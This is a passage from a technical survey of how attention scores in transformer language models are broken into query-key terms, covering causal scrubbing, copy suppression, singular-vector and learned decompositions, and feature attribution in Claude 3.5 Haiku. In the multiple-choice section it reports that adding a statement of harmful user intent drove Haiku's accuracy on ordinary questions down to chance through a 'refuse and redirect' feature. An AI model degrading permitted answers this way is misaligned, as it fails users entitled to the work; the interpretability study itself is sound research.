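In 2022, researchers tested the one-term explanation with causal scrubbing. The analyst states which paths through the network matter, then replaces the activations on all the other paths with activations from an unrelated text. If the statement is right, the model should perform as well as before. This is resample ablation applied to paths, so it can change what reaches a head's queries without changing its keys or values.

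The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers examined two induction heads on web text, at tokens where earlier repetitions help the prediction. The model's loss there was 0.160, and running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The researchers scored each version of the explanation by how much of that 0.053 difference it recovered. The table's first three columns each restrict only one of the three inputs to the heads, and the last restricts all three.

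| What the induction heads get from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 2. Also the other first-layer heads, with attention probabilities from the unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 3. Also tokens up to two positions back, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
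| 4. Also the real attention of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 5. Version 3, with those three heads always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 6. Version 5, with a rule for the previous-token head's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Ignoring position, a second-layer head in this model has nine parts on the query side and nine on the key side, which give 81 terms. Version 1, the one-term explanation, computes only one of these terms entirely from the real text, and it recovers 35%.

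That figure probably understates how much the single term contributes. Causal scrubbing replaces the other 80 terms with wrong ones instead of removing them, so some of the damage may be what Li and Janson call spoofing. The 35% also reflects damage from restricting the values, which don't affect attention. Like most such scores, it measures the model's predictions, not how closely the attention probabilities matched. Even so, restricting the queries alone loses half of the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a query that comes only from the embedding.

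The later versions show which terms were missing. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and they write a transformed version of that token into the residual stream. The induction heads read this version as well as the embedding, and restoring it accounts for most of the improvement in the queries. Tokens further back also matter, because a head that compares two tokens gets a stronger match than one that compares a single token. In the Dursley example, "D" comes before "urs" both times. The previous-token head sometimes attends to an earlier token instead. At the "ve" of "I've", for example, it attends to "I" rather than the apostrophe.

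The original explanation is mostly right that the heads compare the identity of the current token with that of the token before each key, but it is wrong that one pair of layer outputs carries all of this information. Version 5 still describes the induction heads in terms of nearby token identities, but lets several heads supply them, and it recovers 86%.

### Later measurements of induction heads

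Longer matches also get more attention in existing language models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that keys get over twice as much attention when the two tokens before them match the current text as when only one does. Doubling a small attention probability takes an extra contrast of about 0.7. The one-token route accounts for less than 2% of total attention on ordinary prose.

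*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) measured where an induction head's query and key come from in a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. On repeated random tokens, the head gives the correct earlier token an average attention probability of 0.70. It gets 53% of its key through one previous-token head and 35% through another. The first MLP supplies 51% of its query, and a first-layer head that copies the current token supplies 18%. If these shares multiplied, the largest term, which pairs the first MLP with the first of the previous-token heads, would make up about 27% of the score.

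The head depends on the previous-token information, since zeroing both previous-token heads lowers its attention probability from 0.70 to 0.01. Replacing the first MLP's output with its average over text erases everything that output contains about the current token, yet it raises the probability to 0.80. So the head doesn't need the first MLP to get the token's identity, even though that MLP is the largest contributor to the query. The first layer's attention heads probably supply the identity, because zeroing their output lowers the probability to 0.22.

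The previous-token heads in the same model are a much better example of a dominant term. Their queries and keys are 97% to 98% constant across tokens, and 93% to 94% comes from a constant vector that the first MLP writes at every position. In GPT-2, a term that pairs two constants would cancel in softmax, but this model uses rotary encoding, so the term varies with distance and peaks one position back. One of these heads gives the previous token a probability of 0.99 in the intact model, 1.00 when the MLP's output is replaced by its average, and 0.03 when the output is set to zero.

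Without the slowly rotating pairs of entries, the probability falls to 0.75, even though these pairs subtract nearly the same amount from the score at every distance. The subtraction doesn't cancel, because the constant is stronger at some positions than at others. It apparently keeps a strong copy of the constant further back from outscoring the previous token.

Fittschen and colleagues also built induction heads by hand in an untrained model. Each head compares the current token with the previous-token record, and a match scores 12 on average. If every other position scored 0, a score of 12 would give the match a probability of 0.998 among 256 positions. The actual probabilities are 0.74 to 0.81, presumably because matches vary in strength and the random weights left in place add to the scores.

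Few studies report the full table of terms for an induction head. Catruna and Radoi did so for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The position being predicted holds only a mask symbol, whose embedding doesn't identify the nearby tokens. The query therefore has to come from a first-layer head that copies a neighbouring token, and the term predicted to be largest pairs that head's output at the query position with its output at the key position. In six small models, this term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score at the correct position, while every other term stayed below 2.4.

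Those are values at one position, though, and softmax depends on the differences between scores at different positions. If the term were 0 at the other 511 positions, a value of 8.3 would give the correct position 0.89 of the attention, but a value of 2.7 would give it only 0.03. The heads give it between 0.25 and 0.70. For the weakest heads, either the other terms contribute a lot or the main term is strongly negative at other positions. The largest term in the table is clearly the expected one, but the published numbers don't establish that it is enough on its own to produce the observed attention.

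### Copy suppression

In 2023, *Copy Suppression* applied the same expansion to a head in a complete language model, layer 10, head 7 of GPT-2 small (L10H7). In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that the next word will be "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". An important term should therefore pair the output of the component that made the prediction with a key-side part that identifies the token.

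The paper tested this on the indirect object task. At the end of the sentence about Mary and John, the Name Mover Heads have already predicted "Mary", and L10H7 attends more to "Mary" than to the first "John". When the paper expands the difference between these two scores, the largest terms pair the outputs of two Name Mover Heads, L9H6 and L9H9, with the output of the first MLP, MLP0. These terms are already contrasts between the two names, so they explain why L10H7 attends more to one than the other, but not why it attends to names at all.

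The embedding identifies the key token directly, but GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, and later layers appear to use MLP0's output to identify tokens instead. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream just after MLP0 had added its output slightly lowered the model's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044. As with the induction heads, the token's identity reaches the head mostly through a different part of the residual stream from the one it started in.

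They then divided each term into four by splitting the key side into parts parallel and perpendicular to MLP0's direction, and the query side into parts parallel and perpendicular to the direction that predicts "Mary". The perpendicular part of the query contributed slightly more than the parallel part.

Results on ordinary web text agree. Keeping the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly preserves 95.2% of the head's effect on the model's output. Recomputing the attention scores from each token's own prediction direction preserves only 25%. Adding the directions of similar words and a fitted scale and offset for every token raises this to 61%. So "attends to tokens the model is predicting" describes the head's behaviour well, but the single direction this description seemed to imply accounts for only part of its scores.

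The Name Mover Heads' effect on other heads also helps explain why ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5% in the original work on this task. Without their prediction, L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 have less to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the recovery in logit difference to these two heads. Other heads normally attend less to a name that the Name Mover Heads have copied. Ablation removes this negative contribution to those heads' attention scores, so they attend to the name and copy it themselves.

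### Attribution on a single prompt

For both causal scrubbing and copy suppression, researchers had to guess which components mattered and then design a test. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which ranks the contributions of all earlier components to a head from a single run of the model. UNPACK keeps the query whole, splits the key-side vectors by component, and scores each component by the standard deviation of its contribution across key positions. A contribution that is equal at every position scores zero, which is correct because adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the attention probabilities.

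The standard deviation counts all positions equally, a weakness it shares with relative attention. In the earlier example with a target, a strong rival and ten weak positions, terms $X$ and $Y$ would get almost identical scores, 1.12 and 1.11, although only removing $Y$ has much effect on the target's probability. On real text, the measure works reasonably well. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers removed individual components from the input of all later attention layers. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the resulting damage was 0.72 to 0.86.

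UNPACK can also trace credit backwards from the model's answer, dividing it at each head among the components that contributed to that head's queries, keys and values. On 100 prompts from the indirect object task, the highest-ranked of the four heads that push attention away from "John" had a median rank of 1 among contributors to the Name Mover Heads' queries, but only 10 among contributors to their keys. Previous-token heads appeared among the contributors to induction heads' keys in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3. Wang and colleagues needed altered sentences to establish these connections.

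Those ranks leave out the heads in layer 0. With layer 0 included, the median ranks worsen from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 7. Chen and colleagues compared the prompts with others that contain three different names, so that no name repeats. The share of credit going to L8H6, one of the four heads, fell from 1.46% to 0.60%, while the share going to a layer-0 head rose slightly, from 13.26% to 13.61%. The researchers suggest that layer-0 heads act like a bias, contributing whether or not the task is present.

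The way UNPACK divides credit may be partly responsible. It uses each component's contribution to the score at one key position, without subtracting what the component contributes at the others. A component that raises every score equally can therefore get a lot of credit without affecting attention. UNPACK still needed a set of altered sentences to tell such components apart from useful ones. It also splits only one side of a score at a time, so it gives the totals of the table's rows and columns but not the individual terms.

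### Several properties in one output

A large term between two layer outputs shows which components interact, but each output may carry several unrelated properties, and the term adds up the effects of all of them. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, the first MLP's output contains both information about the current token and the constant that the previous-token heads depend on. In GPT-2, the heads that influence where the Name Mover Heads attend carry separate signals about a name's identity and its position.

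These effects can cancel. Suppose the information about identity in one output favours "Mary" by 4, while the information about position favours "John" by 4. The contrast is then 0, so an analyst would discard the term. If another prompt reverses the order of the names, the two effects might add up to 8.

The opposite problem occurs when several components write one signal together. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces into which they split attention weights typically span several heads, including for attention to the previous token. If four earlier heads each supply a quarter of one signal, the table has four modest terms and no dominant one, even though the later head makes a single comparison. An analyst could find that comparison by adding the four terms, but only if they already knew the terms belonged together. Researchers have since tried to avoid both problems by splitting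 the score by learned features instead, including for induction heads.

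## Terms taken from the head's weights

Using the head's own weights to split the vector at each position into parts can also avoid both problems. The weights act on the summed vector the same way whichever layers wrote it, so a part defined by them can combine a signal from several earlier heads into one term. If one output carries two properties in different directions, those properties can end up in separate terms.

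### One term per singular direction

The singular value decomposition of the QK matrix supplies such parts without any training. Substituting it into the attention score gives

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{r=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}(x_i\cdot u_r)\,\sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot x_j).$$

Each $u_r$ forms a term only with its partner $v_r$, because $u_r^\top W_{QK}\,v_q=0$ for every other $v_q$, whereas a layer output forms a term with every key-side part. A layer-10 head in GPT-2 small therefore has at most 64 terms per pair of positions instead of about 17,424, and they still sum exactly to the score.

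In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) proposed that when a head attends to a token because of a few specific properties, only a few of these terms are large. They call this sparse attention decomposition. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts from the indirect object task and looked at cases where a head gave one token more than half of its attention. In each case they set aside the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three.

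The number of terms a head used depended on its function. L4H11, a previous-token head, mainly used one. L8H6, which pushes the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John", consistently used about six. L3H0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, used a broad set. Franco and Crovella argue that recognising an adjacent token may take only one direction, whereas checking that two tokens are identical means comparing them along all directions.

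The selected directions also made it easier to see which earlier heads mattered. Franco and Crovella measured how much earlier heads contributed to the queries of two Name Mover Heads. When they used all 64 directions, many earlier heads scored highly, and the ones that Wang and colleagues had identified did not stand out. When they used only the selected directions, L8H6 stood out for both Name Mover Heads.

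### A toy model with known features

Mathematically, a singular vector need not match a feature, meaning a direction the model uses to represent some property, such as being a name. In their study of singular vectors, Franco and colleagues therefore trained a toy model in which they could observe both the singular vectors and the features.

In its basic version, the model has 20 features in a 10-dimensional space. Each token is a sum of the features present in it, each with a random strength. One part of the training loss trains the model to recover those strengths from the token, which encourages the features to point in different directions. The other trains an attention head to reproduce target attention probabilities. The researchers set these targets by choosing how much each pair of features, one in the query token and one in the key token, should add to the score.

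In the simplest experiment, only one pair of features mattered. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. Both features also became perpendicular to the other 18. This matters because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular too.

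In a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions, the researchers gave 20 pairs of features target strengths from 26 down to 7, and all 40 features aligned with singular vectors. In a smaller run with four pairs, the pairs aligned one at a time, strongest first. The first query-side singular vector settled at around step 1,500 and the second at around step 4,000, after which the second feature moved abruptly towards being perpendicular to the first feature.

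### The theorem and feature correlations

For the case of one pair, with feature $x_1$ in the query and $y_1$ in the key, Franco and colleagues prove that training has a unique best solution:

$$W_{QK}^{\star}=\alpha\,(C_X^{-1}x_1)(C_Y^{-1}y_1)^\top,\qquad C_X=\sum_n x_n x_n^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $C_Y$ is the same sum as $C_X$ for the key-side features. This matrix has rank one, so the score has a single singular-vector term and no remainder.

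The singular vectors point along $x_1$ and $y_1$ only if the full set of features spreads evenly in all directions, which makes $C_X$ and $C_Y$ multiples of the identity. Otherwise the head corrects for overlap between features. For example, suppose there are two query-side features, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.6,0.8)$. The query-side singular vector then points along $C_X^{-1}x_1=(1,-0.75)$, which has a dot product of 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. This lets the head detect $x_1$ without responding to $x_2$, but the singular vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with $x_1$. Multiplying it by $C_X$ recovers the feature's direction.

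In the proof, the target attention probabilities come from a rank-one matrix of exactly this form, which is the least-squares fit to the rule "1 if both features are present, 0 otherwise". The theorem shows only that a head trained on those probabilities alone must end up with the same matrix, even though adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output.

A second theorem covers features that spread almost evenly, but its guarantee is useful only if a measure of unevenness stays below about 0.11 on both sides. The researchers measured values from 10 to 55 for features that sparse autoencoders found in GPT-2 small, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. They instead tested values like these in the toy model, with the features frozen, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. Even a random direction in ten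 dimensions has an average similarity of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

### Sparsity in Pythia-160M

A language model comes with no list of its true features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few singular-vector terms should supply most of a position's relative attention, its score minus the mean score of its competitors. For contributions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, they measure sparsity as

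$$S=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_r |c_r|\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_r c_r^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 if all contributions have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. With $k$ equal contributions and the rest zero, it is $k/n$, so four out of 64 give 0.06. Independent draws from a normal distribution would give about 0.64.

They followed 12 heads of Pythia-160M through 130 training checkpoints on one prompt, in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew. On average, $S$ fell during training. In the trained model, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reconstruct a head's relative attention. Most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 small, using 128 prompts, also needed only a few.

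The count by itself is weak evidence. It includes only as many of the largest terms as are needed to reach the total, so it ignores any smaller terms that cancel each other. If a head's 64 terms were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, a total of 8 would be unremarkable, and the largest four or five terms would usually be enough to reach it. The rule from 2024 has the same weakness. $S$ is more informative because it includes the cancelling terms.

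The control experiment is more convincing. The researchers randomly rotated the two sets of singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, and the drop in $S$ during training disappeared. So the sparsity depends on how the trained directions line up with the vectors the head receives, rather than on a few large singular values. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that a head could use a few directions consistently without each of them representing a single feature.

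### Large terms from small singular values

In the Pythia heads, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because each term is the product of a singular value, a query component and a key component. A singular value of 10 with two components of 0.1 contributes 0.1 before scaling, while a singular value of 1 with two components of 3 contributes 9. Simplifying a head by keeping only the directions with the largest singular values could therefore discard the term that decides where it attends.

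Sanyal and colleagues rank directions using data as well as weights. They multiply each singular value by the standard deviations of the queries' components along $u_r$ and the keys' components along $v_r$. A direction along which all keys have the same component therefore ranks last, however large its singular value. This is correct in a model without rotary encoding, because the direction's term is the same for every key and cancels in softmax. Their ranking also predicts which layers can lose directions with little increase in prediction error. In Llama-2-7B, truncating four layers identified as redundant by the ranking raised perplexity, a measure of this error, from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating four other layers raised it to 8.11.

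But the ranking treats queries and keys alike, even though softmax compares keys separately for each query. If every query has the same nonzero component along $u_r$ while the keys differ along $v_r$, the ranking gives the direction a score of zero, yet the term favours some keys over others for every query. The dominant term in the models trained to find the largest number comes close to this case because its query side is almost constant.

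### When singular vectors split or merge pairs

Some of the Pythia heads stayed much less sparse than others, which Franco and colleagues suggest may be because more features play a role in them. Another possible reason is that singular vectors aren't unique when singular values are equal. Suppose a head matches $x_1$ with $y_1$ and $x_2$ with $y_2$, all perpendicular and equally strong, and a match scores 10. One valid decomposition has a term for each pair. Another uses the sum and the difference of $x_1$ and $x_2$, paired with the sum and the difference of $y_1$ and $y_2$. For a query containing only $x_1$, this gives:

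| Term | Key with $y_1$ | Key with $y_2$ | Other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum directions | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference directions | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| **Score** | **10** | **0** | **0** |

With 98 other keys, the full score gives the key with $y_1$ a probability of 0.996. The first term alone gives it 0.38, and the second alone gives it 0.60. In the decomposition with one term per pair, a single term would have been enough. A head that treats all matching tokens alike, as L3H0 might, would plausibly have many nearly equal singular values. The toy models did not have this problem because every pair had a different strength.

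A head may also need to match more pairs than it has dimensions. Franco and colleagues trained toy heads with five dimensions on up to ten pairs. The strongest pairs each kept their own singular vectors, while the weakest all shared the last. The head can't separate the pairs that share a vector, so it may match the query feature of one with the key feature of another. Real heads may well have this problem, since in theory a head in GPT-2 small can check for about 49,000 pairs with only 64 dimensions.

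In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) add the biases to the QK matrix as an extra row and column before decomposing it, as Franco and Crovella did in 2024. The terms still add up to the score, but the singular vectors generally differ from those of the matrix without biases. In GPT-2, the key bias changes these vectors even though its total contribution cancels in softmax.

Ahmad and colleagues then scale each direction's contribution by a learned number between 0 and 1. Training pushes as many of these numbers as possible towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. They find that a Name Mover Head carries out several overlapping functions along different singular directions, so one term may not be enough to describe a head.

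### Learning the parts of the weights

Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, and each head has its own set. Bushnaq and colleagues drop both restrictions by splitting the weights of their four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into trained rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, and their directions don't have to be perpendicular.

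A separate network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance at every token, as a number between 0 and 1. Fully or partly removing a subcomponent with importance 0, alone or in any combination with other unimportant subcomponents, should not change the model's output. Training tests random combinations and combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and it penalises the number of subcomponents marked as important.

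Testing combinations of pieces prevents some arbitrary splits. If two pieces cancel, removing both does no harm but removing only one does, so the method can't mark both as unimportant. Testing combinations should also discourage splitting one mechanism into many narrow pieces, because leaving the supposedly unused pieces switched on would distort the output. In separate runs with half to four times as many available pieces as the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

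The main run used about 10,000 of its 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. The model's second attention layer (layer 1) used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which make 720 possible pairs.

### Static and data-dependent interaction strength

Let query piece $c$ read the direction $a_c$ and write $b_c^h$ into the query of head $h$. Let key piece $d$ read $a'_d$ and write $b_d^{\prime h}$ into the key. The model uses rotary encoding, so the two written vectors meet through a rotation $R_\tau$ that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the positions. The pair's contribution to the score, before the usual scaling, is

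$$\underbrace{(x_i\cdot a_c)}_{\text{query activation}}\;\underbrace{(b_c^h)^\top R_\tau\, b_d^{\prime h}}_{\text{match at distance }\tau}\;\underbrace{(a'_d\cdot x_j)}_{\text{key activation}},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized vectors that enter the head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this the data-dependent interaction strength. Once scaled, it is an ordinary query-key term.

Static interaction strength describes the same pair independently of any particular text. It replaces the two activations with the lengths of $a_c$ and $a'_d$, and gives each length the sign that the activation usually has on tokens where the piece is important. Apart from those signs, it depends only on the weights. Plotting it against the distance between tokens shows whether the interaction is stronger for nearby tokens, distant ones or neither.

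To compare heads, the researchers subtract each head's mean static strength and divide by the standard deviation. They argue that differences in scale between heads don't matter because each head has its own softmax. But softmax is sensitive to scale, so the standardized values can be used to rank pairs within a head but not to tell whether a pair is strong enough to determine the attention probabilities.

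To test how closely any set of pairs reproduces a head's attention, an analyst can add up the pairs' data-dependent values at every key position, scale the sums, apply softmax, and compare the result with the actual attention probabilities.

One example is the pair q:316 and k:329 in layer 1. These pieces are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively, so they carry little information about which tokens are present. In several heads, their static strength is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing the pair's term from the sum eliminates attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly. This pattern resembles that of the previous-token heads Fittschen and colleagues studied.

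Bushnaq and colleagues also removed q:316 from the model and saw a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Removing any other query piece had hardly any effect. However, removing q:316 deletes every term that involves it, including those with k:119, a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Only the other experiment, which removes one pair from the sum, tests a single term.

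### A query piece that often has no effect

The query piece 1.attn.q:308 responds to copula verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is strongly active on most of them, but it is usually causally important only when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it is" or "there seems". In "she is", it tends to be active but not causally important.

Each term is the product of a query piece's activation, a key piece's activation and the match between them, so a large query activation alone doesn't mean that attention depends on it. In layer 1, q:308 interacts most strongly with two key pieces, k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Suppose q:308 has an activation of 5 on "is", k:218 has an activation of 4 on "it", and their match is 0.3. The term is then 5 × 4 × 0.3 = 6 before scaling. If no earlier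 token activates either key piece, both terms are zero at every position, however active q:308 is.

The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect, because causal importance measures the effect on the model's output, and the piece could in principle change attention on "she is" without changing the prediction. But the interaction strengths support the explanation, since they are largest in L1H3, with a smaller contribution in L1H5, and the attention goes from the verb back to "it". The match is also crude, since a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

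The two key pieces overlap for "it is", but only k:218 detects "it" in "make it probable". Removing one of the two terms might therefore have little effect on some sentences and a large effect on others.

### What counts as one term

| | Singular vectors | Learned subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Where the parts come from | The head's QK matrix | Training on the whole model and its text |
| Directions | Perpendicular | Free to overlap |
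| Pairing | Each query direction with one key direction | Any query piece with any key piece |
| Scope | One head | All heads in a layer |
| Terms per head | At most the head's dimension, 64 in GPT-2 small | 720 pairs in use in layer 1 of the four-layer model |
| What is left over | Nothing | The original weights minus the pieces |

A singular-vector term is one channel of one head. The pair q:316 and k:329 acts on several heads, with a different strength in each, so an analyst using singular vectors would need at least one term per head to describe the same behaviour. The 720 pairs share 15 query pieces, so they can give each head a QK matrix of rank 15 at most, although the head has 128 dimensions.

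Neither kind of term shows which earlier layers produced the signal. ACC++, from Franco and colleagues, adds that information by also splitting by layer output.

The two methods also fail in different circumstances. Singular vectors can mislead when the relevant features overlap, when several pairs are equally strong or when a head matches more pairs than it has dimensions. Subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, but the method relies on being able to remove unimportant pieces in any combination, which is only partly true of the trained decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove pieces marked unimportant, the model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

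## Terms taken from features in the activations

A head's weights determine which directions it can match, but an analyst still has to work out what each direction represents. Researchers often try to learn parts that are easier to interpret from the vectors a model produces as it processes text.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, and researchers usually train it on a large sample of vectors from one layer of a model. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from the few that remain:

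$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad x\approx b+\sum_f z_f v_f.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. The dictionary can have many more directions $v_f$ than $x$ has dimensions, and the directions can overlap, so the dictionary can represent features in superposition.

A feature is at first identified only by a number. Researchers label it by reading the passages where it is most active, or by having a language model read them. A feature that is active on "Aunt" and "Mr." might get the label "title before a name". Liu and Deng object that such a label describes when a feature is active and doesn't establish what it does in the model.

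### QK attribution

Kamath and colleagues use the name QK attribution for expanding a score into such features, plus a constant and an error on each side. The term for feature $f$ at the query position and feature $g$ at the key position is

$$t_{fg}=z_f(i)\;z_g(j)\;\frac{v_f^\top W_{QK}\,v_g}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Apart from normalization, the last factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same in every text, while the two strengths vary. If 60 features are active at each position, each score has 3,600 such terms, plus the ones that involve a constant or an error.

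Many of the largest may cancel in softmax. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* removes some of these before learning any features, by subtracting the average vector at each position in the text. It then trains a crosscoder, an autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers, on what is left. The score splits into four groups of terms:

| Query side | Key side | What the group describes |
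|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | How far back the head looks by default |
| Average | Features | Tokens that attract attention whatever the query |
| Features | Average | Mostly uniform across keys, so softmax cancels most of it |
| Features | Features | Particular query features that match particular key features |

The paper plots the last group as a grid for one pair of positions in an example text. In this grid, one pair of features interacts far more strongly than any other, so its term could be dominant if its contrasts are also large.

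### "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary Sue"

To explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" after the second "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to carrying "Sally" forward, then expanded the attention scores of the heads that contributed most. Two kinds of interaction stood out, one that draws attention to names in general and one that draws it to names of aunts and uncles.

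They tested the second kind by changing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only where the selected heads use them to compute attention. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to make this change in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, partly because other heads compensated. The result shows that these heads depend on the key-side features, but it doesn't show which query-side features those match.

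Previous-token heads supply the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally". Their scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. That match alone doesn't distinguish the adjacent title from other titles, so position probably contributes too, as it does in the previous-token heads that Fittschen and colleagues studied.

When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", two separate matches favour "Sue". "Mary" features in the query match "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" features match each other. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle". With invented values, the table looks like this:

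| Query-side feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt/uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of aunt/uncle | 0 | 3 |

A table like this has rank 2. In a rank-one table, every entry is a row number times a column number, so two large entries on the diagonal would force the other two to be large. The head is therefore making at least two comparisons. If both terms were zero at 19 other positions, "Sue" would get a probability of 0.96 from the two together but only 0.51 from either one, so neither would be dominant. The real list is longer because several other interactions contribute independently. For this prompt, the list is the only evidence, and no intervention confirms it.

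Kamath and colleagues intervened on features for the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est", which the model completes with "grand". Weakening "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

### Multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues also asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. A small group of heads attends to the tokens of option B, where a "correct answer" feature is active. Two terms involve that feature. One pairs it with the constant on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers regardless of which query features are active. The other pairs it with query features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question.

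To test this, they weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B, and in further runs also added it to option A or C. The model's choice changed as the explanation predicts. They could only partly trace where the "correct answer" feature comes from, because error terms hid the information arriving from other tokens.

The same heads can also fail to find the right answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary follow-up in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. Adding a statement that the user intended harm reduced its accuracy to 48.1%, about chance. In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still stronger on the right option.

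The positive term with "correct answer" was still there, but a negative term now lowered the score. It came from the interaction between a query feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" and "harm detection" features in the keys. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs, while the interaction between "refuse and redirect" and "correct answer" was negligible. Weakening "refuse and redirect" raised accuracy to 93%.

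Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the negative term can favour the wrong option only if the harm features are stronger on the right one. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option, or weakening it on the right one, should therefore help. Strengthening it raised accuracy to 81%, but weakening it didn't help consistently. Anthropic suggests that several features may carry information about harm, in which case weakening one would leave much of the negative term in place.

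A study of Llama 3 models, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, raises a different objection. If a prompt lists the options before the question, the model can't know which option is correct when it processes them, and the causal mask prevents it from marking one later, so heads can't rely on "correct answer" features to choose an option. Yet in three combinations of model and task, accuracy was above 90% with either order, and nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer. However, the study compares heads, not query-key terms, and the same head could match "correct answer" features when the question comes first and the content of the options when they come first.

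### Fuzzy induction

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing where heads attend across many texts. One example is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that performs a loose version of induction. In a poem, it attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The largest term in the attention score pairs a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. An ordinary induction head would match token identity instead. This head copies the same information as an ordinary induction head, so only its attention scores make the induction loose.

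An attribution like this explains one pair of positions and may not generalise. For example, Haiku splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and another head attends from the second piece to the first. The terms in that head's score pair the feature for "1" with features for the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head does the same for every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tried each of those years and found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

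A third head attends to items that don't belong in a list. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. The comparison between country and city therefore mainly lowers the scores of the country's own four cities and contributes almost nothing to the foreign city's score.

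### Learning which pairs matter

Autoencoder features have to reproduce a model's whole vector, including much that doesn't affect a particular head. In 2024, researchers working on GPT-2 small tried to learn features and feature pairs specifically for attention, mainly because softmax makes some changes in score irrelevant. If one key scores 10 and another drops from 0 to −5, the second key's probability falls from about 0.00005 to practically zero. The drop has practically no effect on the head's output, but a dictionary trained to reproduce queries and keys still has to account for it. The researchers thought that much of the variation in queries and keys had similarly little effect.

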